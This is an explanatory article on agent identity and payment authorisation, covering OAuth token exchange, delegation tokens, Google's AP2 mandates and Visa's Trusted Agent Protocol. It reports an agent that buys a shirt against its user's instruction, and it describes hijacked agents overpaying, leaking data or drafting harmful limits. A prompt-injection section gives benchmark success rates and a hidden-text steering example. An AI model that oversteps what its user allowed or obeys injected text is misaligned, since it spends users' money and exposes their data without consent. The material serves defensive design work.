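The easiest way to let an agent act for someone is to give it their password, or to let it work in a browser where they are already logged in. The website then receives the same login details as it would from the user. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for people who run public services and businesses, adds that an agent in the user's browser or phone may also send the same device information. Bot detection software may notice suspicious behaviour but can't tell whether the user asked for it.

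The website will therefore log the order under the user's name, whether it came from the user, the agent or someone who had hijacked the agent. The website can't give the agent less access than the user has, and the user may have to change the password to shut the agent out. NIST considers this especially serious for payments and health records, where someone may later need to prove who did what. Loosemore advises treating a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not that a person is at the keyboard.

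With OAuth, the standard that connected Drift to its customers' Salesforce accounts, the agent gets its own token, so the user doesn't have to share a password. But the permission can still be too broad. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys the shirt anyway. The shop accepts the order because the agent's token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier, allows purchases. Only the company that provides the agent has a record of the instruction not to buy.

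### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

An extension of OAuth called token exchange, published in 2020, can put both names in one token. Suppose Ana asks an agent to check her bank statements:

1. Ana logs in to her bank and agrees that the agent may read her statements. The agent receives a token that records her consent.
2. The agent sends this token to the bank's authorisation server, together with another token that proves the agent's own identity.
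3. The server checks both and issues a new token. It names Ana as the customer and the agent as the "actor", the party doing the work. It also states what the agent may do and when the permission ends.
4. The agent presents the new token to the bank's statement service, which hands over the statements and records that the agent read them for Ana. If the agent asks for a transfer, the bank refuses, because the token doesn't allow it.

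The bank can now tell Ana from her agent, and she can cut the agent off without changing her password. However, token exchange also lets a server issue a token that names only Ana, which brings back the original problem, so the bank has to choose the version that names both Ana and the agent.

Agents often pass work to other agents. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth works well for delegation to one agent but not along a chain of agents. A token can list the earlier agents in the chain, but under the token exchange standard that list is only a record, and services are to base their decisions on the current agent.

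In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) propose tokens whose permissions can only shrink at each step of delegation. In their example, a user gives a travel agent called Atlas a signed budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris. Atlas gives a flight agent a budget of $1,500 and permission to hold seats but not to pay for them. Once the user approves the whole plan, Atlas revokes the permissions to hold bookings and issues new ones to pay exact amounts. An airline can check every signature back to the user and refuse if any agent granted more than it had received.

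That check doesn't limit the total. If Atlas gave $1,500 each to agents for flights, hotels, restaurants and local transport, each grant would be under $5,000, but together they would total $6,000. The chain presented to each service would be valid, so someone would have to keep a running total.

The user can also stop everything by revoking Atlas's token, but only if services check its status before acting. In most cases, Subramanian and Sengupta accept the delay this check adds, because a token that services can verify offline is very hard to revoke.

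### How Google's Agent Payments Protocol works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It centers on mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet or card network, which supplies the means of payment. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a guide to using AP2 with a related shopping standard, explains that the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

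If Ana is present at the end of the purchase, she can approve the final basket herself. If she will be away, she first signs "open" mandates that set limits, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a specific purchase within those limits.

Suppose Ana wants a certain pair of running shoes for no more than $100 and leaves her agent to wait for the price to fall. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the steps for a purchase like this one:

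1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate, which lists the shoes and the shops Ana would accept, and an open payment mandate with a limit of $100. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen controlled by ordinary software instead of an AI model, shows Ana the limits and asks her to confirm them, for instance with a fingerprint. It then signs both mandates.
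3. The price drops to $95. The shop signs the contents and price of the basket.
4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the signed basket, so nobody can use them for a different one.
5. The credential provider compares the closed payment mandate with Ana's limits and releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The shop compares the closed checkout mandate with its basket and with Ana's list. It then sends the payment token to its payment processor.
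7. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this basket and takes the payment. The shop and the processor both sign receipts.

The trusted surface can sign with a key tied to a credential that Ana already holds, such as a digital version of her payment card. Otherwise it signs with a key belonging to the company that provides the agent, and the shop and credential provider must trust that the company asked Ana. The company must prevent the agent from using this key, or a hijacked agent could approve its own limits.

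### Where a $140 purchase fails

If the shoes cost $140, the credential provider stops the purchase at step 5. The limit in Ana's mandate is 10,000 cents and the agent is asking for 14,000, so the provider refuses to release a payment token.

| Check | Who makes it | Shoes at $95 | Shoes at $140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signatures on the payment mandates are valid | Credential provider | Pass | Pass |
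| The price is within Ana's $100 limit | Credential provider | Pass | Fail |
| The shoes and the shop are on Ana's list | Shop | Pass | Not reached |
| The payment token belongs to this basket | Payment processor | Pass | Not reached |

The shop would not have caught the problem by itself. AP2 defines two kinds of limit for checkout mandates, one on shops and one on items, and neither includes a price.

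A hijacked agent could try to get around the limit by writing $95 in the payment mandate for a $140 basket. The credential provider might approve it because, to protect Ana's privacy, AP2 shows the provider only a hash of the basket. The payment processor would then have to notice that a token for $95 does not cover a $140 basket.

The $100 limit also applies to each payment, not to the total. The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, forbids an agent to use its mandates for another purchase unless it has received a signed rejection of the previous one. The documentation suggests having ordinary code guard the agent's signing key to enforce this. Credential providers and payment companies may reject a repeat purchase, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If neither safeguard worked, the agent could buy two pairs for $190. AP2 has a separate budget limit for users who want to allow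 several payments, and the company checking it must keep a running total.

The documentation is still inconsistent in places. It defines the price limit as a whole number of cents, but its example shows a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If the agent's software wrote Ana's $100 limit as 10,000 cents and the credential provider's software read the number as dollars, the provider would approve purchases of up to $10,000.

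The error codes also overlap. One ends the attempt, while another lets the shop or the credential provider bring Ana back to approve the purchase herself. Either code could apply to a price above the limit, so two providers might respond differently to the same $140 request.

### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa's system mainly identifies which agent is contacting a shop. Visa developed it with Cloudflare, according to Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that agents sign their requests under the same standard that Web Bot Auth uses. The shop, or the network company that delivers its pages, checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

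Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* reports that the protocol's signed information includes the agent's intent, such as viewing or buying a particular product. The protocol also has signatures that help the shop recognise the customer and take the payment.

Any operator can publish a key for Web Bot Auth, but Visa decides which agents enter its registry. The registry gives a shop some assurance about an agent it has never dealt with. But if Visa approved an impostor by mistake, the impostor could deceive every shop that relied on the registry.

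If Ana's agent tried to buy the $140 shoes, the check described in Visa's overview would confirm that the agent was genuine and approved, but it would not compare the price with Ana's limit. Eco notes that the protocol moves no money and works in front of whatever payment system the shop uses, so the payment system or the card's issuer would have to enforce the limit.

A shop could use both protocols. AP2 restricts what an agent can do without requiring anyone to trust the agent. It leaves shops to decide separately which agents to deal with, and Visa's registry could help them do that.

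### How far each system is in use

More than 60 companies supported AP2 at its launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords. Two of its working groups are continuing the work. AP2 has reached version 0.2, with sample code for card payments and for x402, another payment protocol.

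Visa launched its protocol in October 2025, initially for its own network, and said it was working with Coinbase to make the protocol compatible with x402. The published code, described in Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, includes a demonstration agent and a sample shop.

A list of supporters doesn't show how many purchases go through a system. Loosemore wrote in August 2026 that agents were beginning to pay by themselves, but only "at the margins". The briefing also cites a 4,700% rise in visits to US online shops from AI services in the year to July 2025. That growth started from a tiny base, and most of the visitors were people using AI to research products, not agents buying them.

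### When every signature is valid and the purchase is wrong

Suppose Ana's agent, while comparing prices, reads a product page containing hidden text that steers it to one seller. The agent buys the shoes there for $99, although another shop on Ana's list has them for $80. Ana didn't want this purchase, but nobody has stolen or forged anything. Her limits are genuine, the agent signed with its own key, and the shop signed the basket.

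This kind of attack, called prompt injection, works because an AI model receives both its user's instructions and the material it reads as text, and doesn't always keep the two apart. AP2's designers consider prompt injection infeasible to prevent with current methods, so they treat every AI model in a transaction, including the user's own agent, as a potential attacker.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, tested how often agents built on 19 models were diverted by hostile instructions in the material they read. The attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average according to an AI judge, and in 15.4% according to a rule-based check. The agents had no added defences and every run contained an attack, so an agent in ordinary use would be diverted much less often. Results also varied widely between tasks. The average includes older models such as GPT-5 as well as newer ones such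 as GPT-5.4.

The practical risk depends on how common the attacks are. If one web page in 1,000 contained an attack and an agent read 50 pages for each task, a 19.6% success rate would mean that attackers diverted about 1% of tasks. For a service that handles a million tasks a day, that would be nearly 10,000 diverted tasks daily.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports lower success rates from a public competition. The 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. An attack counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and conceal it. Participants could see the agent's full conversation, which real attackers often can't.

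Even a success rate of 0.5% gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, someone who made 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In the competition, a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability, so a more capable agent isn't necessarily safer.

### Which harms signed limits contain

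According to AP2's documentation, the protocol's mandates strictly limit the damage if an agent chooses badly. This is largely true of overpayment, but less so of other harms.

| What Ana's hijacked agent might do | Whether her signed limits would stop it |
|---|---|
| Pay $140 for the shoes | Yes, at the credential provider |
| Pay a shop she didn't list | Yes, if the payment mandate also lists the permitted shops |
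| Buy a second pair | Only if the agent's guard code or a payment company catches it |
| Pay $99 when another listed shop charges $80 | No |
| Send her address or private messages to an attacker | No |
| Pay with a card saved in her account at a shop | No, if the shop doesn't ask for a mandate |
| Draft harmful limits before she signs them | Only if she notices |

The payment mandate needs its own list of shops because a dishonest shop would skip checking the checkout mandate. The last row is a weakness because the agent writes the limits that Ana sees on the trusted surface. The screen can display them accurately, but Ana may approve them without reading closely. Few people in Google's survey mentioned a wrong country code on a bank's login page.

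Tighter limits on a mandate reduce the harm a hijacked agent can do, but they also make the agent less useful. A mandate to buy one model of shoe from one shop is fairly safe. If Ana asks for "a nice present for my brother", the agent needs a wide choice of shops and goods, and an attacker who hijacks it has the same choice.

AP2 recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample mandates in its documentation last one hour. But an agent waiting for a price to fall might need a mandate that lasts for weeks.

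Enterprise Security Tech reports on guidance that describes compromised agents with excessive permissions approving payments or changing contracts while appearing legitimate in the logs, so investigators may find little wrong afterwards. Mandates improve those records by showing what the user allowed, but not why the agent chose one permitted purchase over another.

### Limits that apply even without a marker

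Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* briefing recommends that before any action with serious consequences, a service verify who sent the request, confirm that the person's permission covers this exact action, and apply its own limits. Those limits could include a spending cap, a new request for the person's confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the action.

Loosemore argues that a service needs its own limits because many agents will arrive without a marker. The rule "No signature, no entry", which appears in a diagram in the briefing, can only work at an entrance reserved for agents. An agent in Ana's browser appears to the bank as Ana, and a bank that refused every unsigned request would shut out its human customers. The bank can still cap everyone's transfers to new recipients, without having to work out whether a request comes from Ana, her agent, a hijacked agent or a thief with her password.

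The fresh confirmation has to come from Ana herself. If her agent can operate her phone, it may also be able to press "yes", so the bank should ask for something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint. Receipts and refunds help after a bad purchase but can't undo the disclosure of a medical record.

Loosemore is unsure whether the approach used for payments will work for benefits, health or housing. A program can easily compare $140 with $100, but it is much harder to write a rule that an agent may apply only for benefits its user is entitled to. *The infrastructure that makes agent-compatible public services possible* (Liivak, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has a valid mandate and the right credentials but applies for a benefit the citizen isn't eligible for, a mistake that can happen without an attacker.

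### What NIST and the OpenID Foundation recommend

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. The permissions should be narrow and temporary, and should shrink as one agent passes work to another. NIST points to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a program request permission for a specific action, such as paying a stated amount to a stated recipient, instead of general access to an account.

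NIST also warns against asking people to approve too much. Attackers already exploit approval fatigue by sending repeated login requests until the victim accepts one, and an agent that constantly asks permission could train its user to click "allow" without thinking. NIST mentions a possible remedy called "flight plans," in which the user approves a plan of action in advance.

Much of this advice suits companies better than consumers. A company can register its own agents, but a shop has little control over the agents its customers choose. The FIDO Alliance is exploring ways to give agents credentials tied to their users' identities, work that NIST describes as at an early stage. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session scheduled for 10 November on NIST's next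 steps.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, has proposed that agents act openly "on behalf of" a user instead of posing as that user. Otsuka and colleagues agree that this addresses a gap in accountability, but they object that the proposal relies on asking people for consent, which can't keep pace with agents that work by themselves. NIST has a similar worry about constant approvals.

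The OpenID Foundation's standards are also part of the systems now being built. AP2 can use one of them to have a user's digital wallet sign mandates, and NIST recommends another that gives services a common way to check with a central system whether to allow an action. In March 2026, the Foundation's group on threats to AI identity answered a separate NIST inquiry in *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026).

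### Friction, cost and unsettled liability

Every approval takes some of the time an agent was supposed to save. If Ana has to check a list of shops, a price and an expiry date before her agent can buy shoes, she may find it quicker to buy them herself or give the agent her password. NIST accepts that people will keep sharing their logins unless the secure method is also easy.

AP2 also makes work for shops, which have to sign their baskets, check mandates, issue signed receipts and keep records for disputes. A shop can pay its payment processor to do the checking, but a small shop may see little reason to do so while few agents carry mandates. Visa promises much less work. One of its executives told VentureBeat that its protocol was "no-code functionality", although shops may still need to connect to Visa's developer system.

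The records should at least make disputes easier to investigate. In the shirt example, the shop, the agent's provider and the payment company each have an accurate record, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction not to buy. AP2's mandates and receipts make that connection through shared hashes. AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep these records, how someone can retrieve them or who wins the dispute.

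Disputes are hardest to settle when an agent has been hijacked. The shop and the credential provider can prove that they followed Ana's signed limits, and Ana can truthfully say that she didn't want the purchase. The loss might fall on her, the company that provides the agent or the shop, and the attacker may be impossible to find. Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions told NIST that organisations must be able to reconstruct such failures and assign responsibility.

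In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, and would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user has delegated authority. But Fortune points out that the bill doesn't expressly require a verifiable chain of evidence across the companies involved. If the agent's provider, the shop and the payment company all complied, Ana might still have three separate records and no way to connect them.
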